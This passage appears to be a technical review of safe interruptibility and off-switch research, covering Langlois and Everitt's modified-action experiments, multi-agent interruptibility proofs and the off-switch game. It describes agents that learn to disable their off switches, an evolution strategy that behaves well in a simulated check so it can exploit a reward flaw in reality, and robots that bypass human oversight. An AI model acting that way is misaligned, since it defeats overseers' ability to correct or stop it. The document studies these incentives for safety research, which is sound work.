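where R is the reward function, the expectation is over the next state s′ and the maximum is over all actions a′. The policy then takes the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear anywhere in the equation, so its solution is the optimal policy for the task without modifications (Proposition 2). It has neither incentive. The proof takes one line, but it extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning to any modification, including those that depend on the whole policy.

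Sarsa looks for the values of the policy it is following:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

When actions are modified, this equation is ambiguous, because a′ could be the action the agent's policy would choose or the action that actually occurs. Langlois and Everitt call the first version the virtual policy value. It again does not include P_A. A standard theorem shows that a policy is optimal if it always takes the best action according to its own values, so the solution is again the optimal policy for the unmodified task (Proposition 3). Virtual Sarsa learns these values and applies the same idea as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa.

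The second version, the empirical policy value, draws a′ from P_A. For any fixed policy, it gives the true values of acting under modification (Proposition 4), because drawing actions from P_A is the same as following the empirical policy in the unmodified task. But the agent picks its current action as though that action were certain to occur, so it accounts for future modifications but not present ones. This gives it a reason to steer the environment but not to shape its policy.

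The empirical version may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, actions 1 and 2 end the episode and earn 2 and −2, while action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the policy is certain to choose action 3, the supervisor replaces it with action 2. For an agent that always takes action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to action 3. Once it always chooses action 3, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it should switch back to action 1. Choosing randomly between actions 1 and 3 does not help, because action 3 has the higher value whenever the policy is not certain to choose it.

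Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values for the unmodified task, and that empirical Sarsa converges whenever its equations have a solution. Like Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, theirs require every action to occur in every state infinitely often, but Langlois and Everitt assume this and do not specify a switch that sometimes fails.

### What the algorithms did in practice

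Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which the supervisor judges the agent by its behavior in a simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task properly, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting earns −3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and makes the agent abort if the policy exploits the flaw there.

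Each algorithm had 100 training runs of 10 million steps, and all runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column gives the average reward that follows from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
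| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task properly would average 1.8. Q-learning does much worse because it values reality by the best action there, the exploit worth 3. It therefore estimates that choosing reality is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and choosing simulation only 1.2. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs, which in reality is the abort. It values choosing reality at −2.6 and simulation at 0.6, so it chooses simulation, where nobody is checking.

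Only the evolution strategy learned that good behaviour in simulation leads to freedom in reality. The other algorithms can't represent this connection, because they calculate the value of completing the simulated task only from the rewards that follow in the same episode, and the benefit comes in other episodes. An evolution strategy compares whole policies by their total reward, so the benefit affects the policies' scores. However, it needed orders of magnitude more training data to find the connection. Langlois and Everitt describe the result as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent deliberately underperforms in some situations so that its supervisor will trust it where more is at stake.

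They argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the most desirable agents here despite their low scores, because their behavior makes the flaw in the reward function obvious. This argument assumes that a supervisor checks what the agent does. An agent that ignores oversight exploits the flaw openly, but it also exploits the flaw where there is no oversight.

Langlois and Everitt then ran the same four algorithms on versions of the two DeepMind grids. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt had shrunk the whisky grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2 and biased the drunken agent's moves away from the gold, so that drinking would still lower its total reward. In the off-switch grid they used a fixed learning rate, because with the shrinking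 rate that the proofs require, agents were extremely slow to learn how much interruptions reduced their reward. Some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies during training, probably because the rate was fixed, so the algorithm's result in that grid is less clear-cut than the summary suggests.

Their last experiment, reported in an appendix, has no states for the agent to influence. The agent chooses one of three levers, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment determines which lever is pulled. The less likely the policy is to choose a lever, the more likely the environment is to pull it (P_A is proportional to e^(−3π(a))). Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa learned to choose the best lever every time. The environment then pulled it only about 2% of the time, for an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst lever with a probability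 of 65% and the best with a probability of 2%, for an average reward of 0.55. As the theory predicts, empirical Sarsa did not shape its policy to influence how the environment would modify its actions.

In the same experiment, Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more probable when they lead to more reward. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two levers and scored −0.54, the lowest of all the algorithms. They said it behaves differently from all the others they analysed, and left an exact description of its behaviour to future work.

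### Why the on-policy rule fails

Virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, yet they respond to modifications in three different ways.

| Algorithm | Objective | Response to interruptions | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning (off-policy) | Bellman optimality | ignores them | proof for tables of values, and small experiments |
| Virtual Sarsa (on-policy) | virtual policy value | ignores them | proof for tables of values, and small experiments |
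| Empirical Sarsa (on-policy) | empirical policy value | steers the environment to avoid them | proof for tables of values if a solution exists, and small experiments |
| Evolution strategies (on-policy) | reward maximisation | can steer the environment and shape the policy | proof about the objective, and small experiments |
| REINFORCE (on-policy) | not characterised | unlike any of the above | one small experiment |
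| Rainbow with one-step updates (off-policy) | approximately Bellman optimality | left the button alone | neural network in one grid |
| A2C (on-policy) | policy gradient | pressed the button | neural network in one grid |

Virtual Sarsa can fairly be considered not on-policy when people interrupt it, because the agent follows the empirical policy while virtual Sarsa learns the value of a different one. On this reading, the rule fits Q-learning, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa. But the rule becomes less useful, because applying it requires knowing which action enters the update, and that already settles whether the algorithm ignores interruptions. The rule also doesn't separate empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies, although only evolution strategies learned to deceive the supervisor in the simulation experiment.

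An algorithm's objective is therefore the better guide to whether it ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt also conclude that Q-learning and Sarsa can fall well short of maximising reward once something modifies their actions, contrary to the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces agents that do so. Efficient algorithms rely on assumptions about how the world works, and the agents they produce act on those assumptions even when these are false. Designers can use this to make an agent ignore something, such as its off switch.

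### The price of ignoring modifications

An agent that ignores its off switch for this reason will also ignore damage to itself. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will carry out its best plan afterwards, so the agent drinks the whisky. A robot trained in the same way might take a shortcut that wears out a motor, because it values the shortcut as if it will always be able to turn the wheel. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, each algorithm either took account of modifications to the agent's actions in both DeepMind grids or ignored them in both, so none behaved correctly in both.

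Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing whether to record the action the agent intended or the action that occurs. This is the same distinction as the one between "up" and "left" in the corridor. When someone presses the switch, recording the action that occurs makes Q-learning ignore the interruption. When the agent is drunk, recording the action it intended makes Q-learning treat the random stumbling as a property of the world and learn to avoid the whisky.

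The method requires someone to decide beforehand which events the agent should learn from. It also works only if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state. An ordinary description of how the world responds to actions does not cover a supervisor who reacts to the agent's behaviour elsewhere, as in the simulation experiment.

### Tests with larger neural networks

The convergence proofs apply to agents that keep a table with a separate value for each pair of state and action. Rainbow's behaviour in the corridor suggests that the Q-learning result can also hold for neural networks, but that test used a board of at most 100 cells. Research on safeguards for robots has since tested related choices on harder tasks, mostly to see how well the agents learn.

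*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ways to train an agent when a safeguard replaces its dangerous actions. On a simulated quadrotor, PPO, a widely used on-policy method related to A2C, learned noticeably worse when its data contained the safe replacement instead of the action it had proposed. Rainbow, in contrast, needed the action that actually occurred to be recorded in the off-switch grid. This is probably because PPO adjusts the probability of each recorded action on the assumption that its own policy chose it, whereas Q-learning can learn from actions its policy did not choose. Recording the action that occurs is therefore not a general method for achieving safe interruptibility.

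*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines whether a safeguard should be treated as part of the policy or the environment, and tests both versions with A2C and an off-policy algorithm called TD3. The experiments compare how much reward the agents earn, so they don't show whether an agent would go out of its way to avoid the safeguard.

A recent study of drones, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, extends the MAMDP to agents that see only part of their surroundings. It uses PPO with a memory that summarises the flight so far, and handles the recording problem by skipping the steps when a supervisor is steering. During those steps, the drone keeps proposing actions and updating its memory, but the rewards do not directly change how likely it is to propose the same actions again.

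This removes the error at the overridden steps, but probably not the incentive to avoid overrides. The value network still learns from everything that happens, including under the supervisor's control, so actions taken just before an override can still gain or lose credit for what follows, much as in empirical Sarsa. The training could not reveal this effect, because overrides began at random times and the drone could not prevent them.

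The study did find that a standard drone was more likely to collide with other aircraft after a supervisor handed back control, even if the override itself had been safe. The override had put the drone on a path it had not chosen and left less usable information about the task in its memory. The drone's next actions took it further off course, which affected its memory again. The researchers redesigned the network to take in whether a supervisor had just replaced its action and what action the network had proposed. The best design cut collisions after an override by 74% and mission failures caused by overrides by 69%, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. These drones flew more safely because they kept track of interruptions, whereas a safely interruptible Q-learner does best by acting as though nobody will stop it again.

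## Interrupting several learning agents at once

Q-learning ignores interruptions when an agent learns alone, because its update does not depend on who chose the agent's next action. This protection can fail when several agents learn together. If people interrupt one agent, its behaviour changes, and the others learn from the change even though nobody has overridden them. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a group can learn to avoid interruptions even if each member uses an algorithm that would be safely interruptible on its own.

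### Two cars on a narrow road

In the paper's main example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for making good time and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast and keep a large gap. Bob never intervenes, but Adam often takes control and brakes, except when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision.

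Suppose that Bob's car receives these rewards per minute:

| Bob's car | Adam's car drives on | Adam's car brakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| keeps its distance | 10 | 4 |
| follows closely | 9 | −50 |

If Adam never braked, Bob's car would do best to keep its distance. But if Adam brakes half the time when he has room, keeping its distance earns Bob's car an average reward of only 7. Following closely still earns 9, because Adam never brakes when the car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely.

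Using Q-learning or Safe Sarsa in Bob's car would not prevent this. These algorithms ignore forced actions, but nobody has forced Bob's car to do anything. Adam's car still obeys him, but he no longer dares to brake. If it starts to snow and his car is going too fast for the bends, he can't safely slow it down.

Adam might also brake on purpose to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues wanted their definition to cover this case, so they allowed for operators who behave as badly as possible.

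### A definition based on single updates

The 2016 definition compares a learner with the best policy for the uninterrupted task. In a group, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn. Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but learning algorithms often are not guaranteed to reach one. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore based their definition on what the agents learn at each step, rather than on the policies they finally reach.

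Each of the m agents has its own table of Q-values and its own interruption scheme. As before, θ is the probability that an agent obeys once someone has pressed its button. A joint action is a list of one action for each agent. The group has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold for every initiation function and interruption policy:

1. There is a sequence of θ that tends to 1 and still lets the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
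2. For every agent i and every step t, P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

In the second condition, Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ is agent i's table at time t and sₜ is the state. The action aₜ is the joint action if the agent's table covers joint actions, and otherwise the agent's own action. Under this condition, θ does not affect what the agent learns from the step, given the current tables, state and action. Setting θ to 0 turns interruptions off, so the agent learns what it would have learned without them.

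One of the paper's peer reviewers asked how this definition relates to the original. Neither implies the other. An agent that never updates its table satisfies the second condition but may act badly forever. A Q-learner whose learning rate varied slightly with θ could still converge to the best policy, as the 2016 definition requires, but it would violate the second condition at every update.

The new definition also lets interruptions influence which of several equilibria the agents reach. Two robots that meet in a corridor do equally well whether both keep left or both keep right. If operators often steer them to the right, the robots get more practice at passing on that side and may settle on it. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias, which arises because interruptions change how often the agents update each estimate.

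### Exploring as a group

The first condition is harder to satisfy in a larger group. To try a particular joint action, all the agents may have to explore and ignore a press at the same moment. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that, on the n-th visit to a state, each agent should explore with probability c/n^(1/m), with θ set to 1 − c′/n^(1/m).

This schedule seems to contain a slip. With two agents, the probability that both explore and both ignore the press is proportional to 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so the agents may stop trying some joint actions. Using n^(1/(2m)) instead makes the probability proportional to 1/n, which is enough, and it reduces to Orseau and Armstrong's schedule for a single agent. The paper's other schedule, with exploration at c/log t and θ at 1 − c′/log t, does not have this problem, so the theorems that rely on a suitable schedule still hold.

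With the corrected exponent and c′ set to 1, a lone agent reaches the point of obeying 90% of presses on its 100th visit to a state. Each agent in a pair reaches it on the 10,000th visit, and each agent in a group of ten on visit 10^20. These schedules allow for operators who try to interrupt every agent at every step. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that θ could rise faster in practice.

### Agents that observe everyone's actions

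A joint-action learner keeps a separate estimate for each joint action in each state, so it has to see what every agent did. If Bob's car learned this way, it would estimate each of the four rewards in the table separately. Adam's braking would affect how often the car updated each estimate, but not the values it learned.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that joint-action learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule (Theorem 2). A rule is neutral if its formula does not use θ and if the data from a step do not depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the current Q-values. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not, because its data include actions that an operator may have forced. The proof relies on interruptions affecting only which joint action the agents take. After that, the reward and the next state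 depend only on the environment.

The theorem covers what the agents learn, but not how they use it to choose an action. Bob's car still has to predict what Adam's car might do. If it bases this prediction on how often Adam has braked in the past, it will again value keeping its distance at 7 and following closely at 9. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest extending the second condition to everything an agent's policy depends on, including its predictions about others.

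They also suggest minimax, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case for Bob's car is 4 if it keeps its distance and −50 if it follows closely, so it keeps its distance however often Adam brakes. But minimax can be too cautious when the other agents are cooperative. Agents that share a goal can instead aim for the joint action with the highest value, although they need a way to coordinate if several joint actions are equally good.

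Joint-action learning also becomes expensive in large groups. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in every state.

### Agents that observe only their own actions

An independent learner keeps estimates only for its own actions, so its table stays small and it does not need to observe what the other agents do. But if the same action earns different rewards, it can only treat the variation as random. It therefore learns to respond to the other agents as they behave under interruption.

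El Mhamdi and colleagues proved with a simple game that independent Q-learners lack dynamic safe interruptibility (Theorem 3). Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the same reward:

| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plays 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A plays 1 | 0 | 1 |

Operators press both buttons at every step. An interruption makes A play 0 and B play 1. The discount factor is 0, so each agent estimates only its immediate reward.

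Suppose B currently prefers 1. It will play 0 only if it ignores the press, explores, and happens to pick 0, which occurs with probability (1 − θ) × ε/2. This is also the probability that A receives a reward for playing 0. If ε is 0.2, the probability is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. What A learns from playing 0 therefore depends on θ, which violates the second condition.

These agents can learn to do the wrong thing. With θ at 0.9, B plays 1 at least 90% of the time, so A learns to prefer 1. A plays 0 at least 90% of the time, so B learns to prefer 0. If the operators then stop interrupting, A will play 1 and B will play 0, and both will earn nothing until they relearn. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier found that learners in very simple games of this type end up playing an equilibrium when they are not interrupted.

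### Discarding interrupted steps

The fix is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent in the group was interrupted. If so, none of them learns from that step. A button press that an agent ignores does not count as an interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that, with this change, independent learners have dynamic safe interruptibility, provided they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule (Theorem 4).

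In the matching game, the agents keep only the steps in which both followed their own policies. If B prefers 1, A's chance of a reward for playing 0 in those steps is ε/2, regardless of θ. Bob's car would likewise discard the minutes when Adam braked, so it would value keeping its distance at 10 and following closely at 9.

This seems to conflict with Orseau and Armstrong's warning that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. But in the example they cited, from the post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, the designers delete the whole run, including the step that took the agent into the state where operators interrupt it, so the agent learns that it never ends up there. According to the post, the bias persists even if the probability of interruption is slightly below 1.

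El Mhamdi and colleagues delete only the step with the override. The agent keeps the earlier step, so it correctly learns how often it enters, by chance, the state where operators interrupt it. It learns that state's value from the times it ignores the button.

Their proof also requires that whether someone interrupts a step does not depend on the outcome, given the state and the joint action. It may depend on the state at the start of the step. The reviewer who asked about the two definitions also doubted part of this proof, but the argument in the paper's appendix holds, because an agent's decision to obey a press is independent of the action it would otherwise have chosen. In the steps that remain, the agents therefore choose their actions with the same probabilities as if nobody could interrupt them.

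Real passengers may well break this condition by reacting to what the car has just done. Suppose each step lasts a minute, a car skids in 20% of its minutes at high speed, and its passenger brakes in 90% of the minutes with a skid. Out of every 100 minutes at high speed, discarding the 18 interrupted ones leaves 82, and only 2 of those (about 2.4%) include a skid. The car would learn that high speed is much safer than it is. Shorter steps would help, because the skid and the braking would then fall in different steps.

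Shorter steps do not help if Adam brakes because of something the cars can't detect. If they can't detect snow and he brakes mostly when it snows, they will discard most of their data about snowy roads. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agents observe the whole state. Yet they say interruptions are meant to let people respond to situations that the model leaves out. The problem also affects joint-action learners and single Q-learners, because they would get data on high speeds mainly from dry roads.

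### Using the repair in practice

The agents need a reliable signal of every interruption. If one car failed to report its driver's braking, the others would still learn from that braking. The same reviewer noted that cars from different manufacturers might not share this information. In the final version of the paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues replied that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that do not communicate at all, so cars would need common standards.

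The agents may also have to discard most of their data. If passengers independently override each of 100 cars in 1% of steps, about 37% of steps have no interruptions. With 1,000 cars, about 0.004% do. Another reviewer called the method "overly strong". A real system could ignore interruptions to distant cars, but the theorem does not cover this.

The proofs apply only to agents that store their estimates in tables, and the paper reports no experiments. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might overfit to the states where interruptions tend to leave the agents. They suggest training it more often on stored data from agents that had gone a long time without interruption.

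In *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (Brouet, 2017), a press release from the authors' university, Maurer claims that the method works for any number of robots, any type of interruption and any level of complexity. The theorems do not support such a broad claim. In the same release, El Mhamdi says the system works well when mistakes have minor consequences but would not be safe in fully autonomous shuttle buses. He suggests training the software in simulation and then installing it in a car with a low exploration rate. This would suit the method, since a simulated car can ignore its off switch without hurting anyone.

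Three of the four authors later studied a single agent whose perception an adversary can disturb. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) found a trade-off between the agent's chance of eventually following the best policy and its chance of escaping a danger the adversary has created. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents that are unsure what game they are playing and can ask a human what to do. It focuses on this uncertainty instead of on learning updates.

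## Second view: a robot unsure of its goal will leave its off switch working

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems, and the work that followed them, are about what an agent learns from being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what a robot plans when it could disable its off switch beforehand. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said the work grew partly out of talks on AI risk by his co-author Stuart Russell. People often suggested just turning a system off, and did not see that a machine with a task would have a reason to prevent this.

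In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides on the result, Hadfield-Menell explains that designers install an off switch because they do not yet know whether they will want the robot to stop. But a fixed reward function forces them to rank stopping and continuing in advance, so the robot gains either by disabling the switch or by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell concludes that almost any fixed reward function makes the robot either dangerous or useless. The alternative is to give the robot the goal of doing what the human wants, but leave it unsure what that is.

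### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already formally modeled such a robot. In the model, a human and a robot act in the same world. At each step, they see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human observes θ itself. Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games, and *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the 2016 model, known as CIRL, as the base case.

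The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would see its owner make coffee and then try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would try to get coffee for its owner.

The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the 2016 paper, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if only her own two items mattered, she would make two paperclips. The robot would then conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up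 0.04 to gain 3.2. A robot that expects her to do this can learn more from her actions than one that assumes she considers only the value of the items she makes herself.

Assistance games take a lot of computation to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Someone also has to supply the prior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes CIRL as replacing the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions.

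Russell reduces the approach to three principles in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and it can learn about them from the choices people make, including the choice to press an off switch.

### The three moves

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single round. The robot has one action in mind, which would be worth U to the human. She chooses according to U, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

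- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| propose and wait | 0 | U |
| act at once | U | U |
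| switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the game decides whether the human gets a say. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the purpose was to understand a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include a way of bypassing it. The robot's option to act at once represents any method of keeping the human from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a very simple model of many complicated situations, including ones with many people and machines, deception or physical force.

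### The incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth U. A robot that defers, by proposing and waiting, gets U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, so it expects E[π(U)U]. If it does not defer, it can expect E[U] from acting or 0 from switching itself off. The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of these alternatives:

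Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The expectations use the robot's own beliefs. If Δ is positive, the robot strictly prefers to leave the switch working. Comparing deference with each alternative separately gives an equivalent formula:

Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U] ).

The first term is the advantage of deferring over acting at once, which comes from the times the human stops the robot. The second is the advantage of deferring over switching itself off. In slides, Hadfield-Menell calls the first the incentive for corrigibility and the second the incentive for functionality. A robot with only the incentive for corrigibility would accept correction but might prefer to do nothing. If it had only the incentive for functionality, it would work but might disable the switch.

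Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who lets the robot act if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. The proof takes three steps:

1. A robot that defers gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. Its payoff is therefore max(U, 0).
2. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Deferring therefore never does worse than either alternative, so Δ cannot be negative.
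3. If U might be negative, deferring beats acting at once in those cases and equals it in the others, so it is better on average. If U might be positive, deferring beats switching off for the same reason. If both are possible, deferring is the only best move.

Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a rational human approves the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Deferring is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so Δ is 9 − 7 = 2.

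A little doubt is enough for the result to hold. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was worth +10, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so Δ would still be 0.2. Δ shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1 and a rational human, Δ is about 0.40 if the mean is 0 and about 0.13 if the mean is 0.75. Doubling the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 0.75 raises Δ to 0.48.

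Δ is also the most utility the robot would give up to keep its switch. If the switch in the +10/−20 example broke and repairing it took 1 unit of utility, the robot would repair it and then defer, because that would be worth 8 in total and acting at once only 7. The utility-indifferent agents of Soares and colleagues, by contrast, would let the switch break rather than lose any of their work. A positive Δ therefore partly meets their third requirement, that an agent should tend to repair its safety measures.

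The human also benefits when the robot defers. She gets max(U, 0) for the actual value of U, so she is never worse off than with no robot. This holds no matter how inaccurate the robot's probabilities are, as long as it still defers and she chooses correctly. Russell calls a robot provably beneficial when the human can expect more reward with it than without it, whatever her reward function is.

### Why a press differs from a lightning strike

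In the example, a rational human switches the robot off 10% of the time. Suppose instead that lightning switches it off 10% of the time, regardless of what the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, less than the 7 from acting at once, so the robot would disconnect whatever exposes it to lightning. Shutdowns are equally common in both cases, but the human prevents only harmful actions, while nine out of ten lightning strikes prevent a good one.

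More generally, if the robot gets to act with a probability p that does not depend on U, the expected value of waiting is pE[U]. This never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot is at best indifferent to waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that Soares and colleagues in effect studied this version of the problem. In the 2015 model, the button press was a chance event that gave the agent no information about its goal, so indifference was the best available result.

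The same point explains why uncertainty about reward often doesn't change what an agent does. An agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function can replace the possible rewards with their average. A robot facing the gamble between +10 and −20 then behaves exactly like one that is certain of getting 7. But if a human can refuse the action, the uncertain robot gains 2 by waiting for the human's decision, while the certain one gains nothing. This gain is an expected value of information, like the value of the traffic bulletin to the courier, because the human's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative before the robot acts.

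The assistance game also gives Hadfield-Menell and colleagues a partial reply to the objection that an uncertain agent might drug people to satisfy them and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Whatever else it is unsure of, that agent is certain that its goal is to satisfy people, so someone reaching for the switch gives it no reason to change the goal. A robot in an assistance game can treat the same event as evidence that it has misunderstood what people want. The reply works only if the robot's prior includes the possibility that people want something other than satisfaction.

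### When the robot is certain

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U. For such a robot, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. If the robot is certain that U equals some number u, the definition of Δ becomes:

| Value of the action | Δ |
| --- | --- |
| u is at least 0 | −u(1 − π(u)) |
| u is below 0 | uπ(u) |

Neither expression can be positive. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth 7, and the human would wrongly stop it 5% of the time. Δ is then −7 × 0.05 = −0.35, so the robot bypasses her. If she never makes this mistake, Δ is 0 and the robot is indifferent to the switch, as in the 2015 result. "Optimal" in the corollary therefore means only that no other move is better. The condition is also slightly stronger than necessary, because the human only needs to choose correctly at this particular u.

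Equation 4 in the paper, which gives these formulas, swaps the two cases. It gives −u(1 − π(u)) for negative u and uπ(u) for the rest. As printed, Δ could never be negative whatever the human did, although according to the next sentence it is non-negative only if she is rational. The version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence has the same error. A sentence in the proof of their theorem on human error contains a similar swap. Both are writing errors and do not affect the results.

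Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot that knows exactly what people want may still need an off switch, because the human may know something about the world that the robot does not. A warehouse robot could know precisely how much its owner dislikes wet boxes without knowing that the roof leaks over one of the shelves. It would then be unsure of the value of storing boxes there, and Theorem 1 would still apply. In the game, it makes no difference whether the robot's doubt about U comes from doubt about preferences or about facts.

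### How uncertain to make the robot

Since more uncertainty tends to strengthen the incentive to defer, designers might want to make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with a model in which a designer programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how U varies among customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of her own U. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat this indication as noisier than it is.

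In the paper's calculations, the robot's incentive to defer increased with its uncertainty. But the average value to customers was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and it fell when the designer added more uncertainty.

With one possible action and a rational customer, extra doubt would not lower the average payoff, because deferring already gives the best possible outcome. Extra doubt lowers it if customers make mistakes, or if the robot has to choose which of several actions to propose, because the customer can refuse a bad proposal but cannot ask for a better one. Suppose that one action is worth +10 and all the others −20, and that the robot can use the evidence to identify the good one 90% of the time. If the robot defers, the average payoff is 9. A robot programmed to ignore the evidence would choose its proposal at random, and its average payoff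 would be 5 with two actions and 1 with ten. The customer would still prevent every bad outcome, but with ten actions she would have to switch the robot off nine times out of ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the more actions a robot could choose from, the more value the designer had to sacrifice to give it the same incentive to defer. They infer that human oversight will probably become harder to maintain as AI systems make more complex decisions. They advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

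### Limits and the relation to interruptibility

The game has one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer interactions to future work, along with what happens when the robot's model is wrong (misspecification). They also left out any downside to disabling the switch, any doubt the human has about the robot's plans, and any second human.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes it as an important limitation that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself whether to act. In the +10/−20 example, a perfect source would be worth the same as a rational human's decision, because with either one the robot would act when U is +10 and stop when U is −20, for an expected value of 9. The robot would then have no reason to prefer leaving the switch working, and if the human sometimes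 made mistakes, it would do better to disable the switch.

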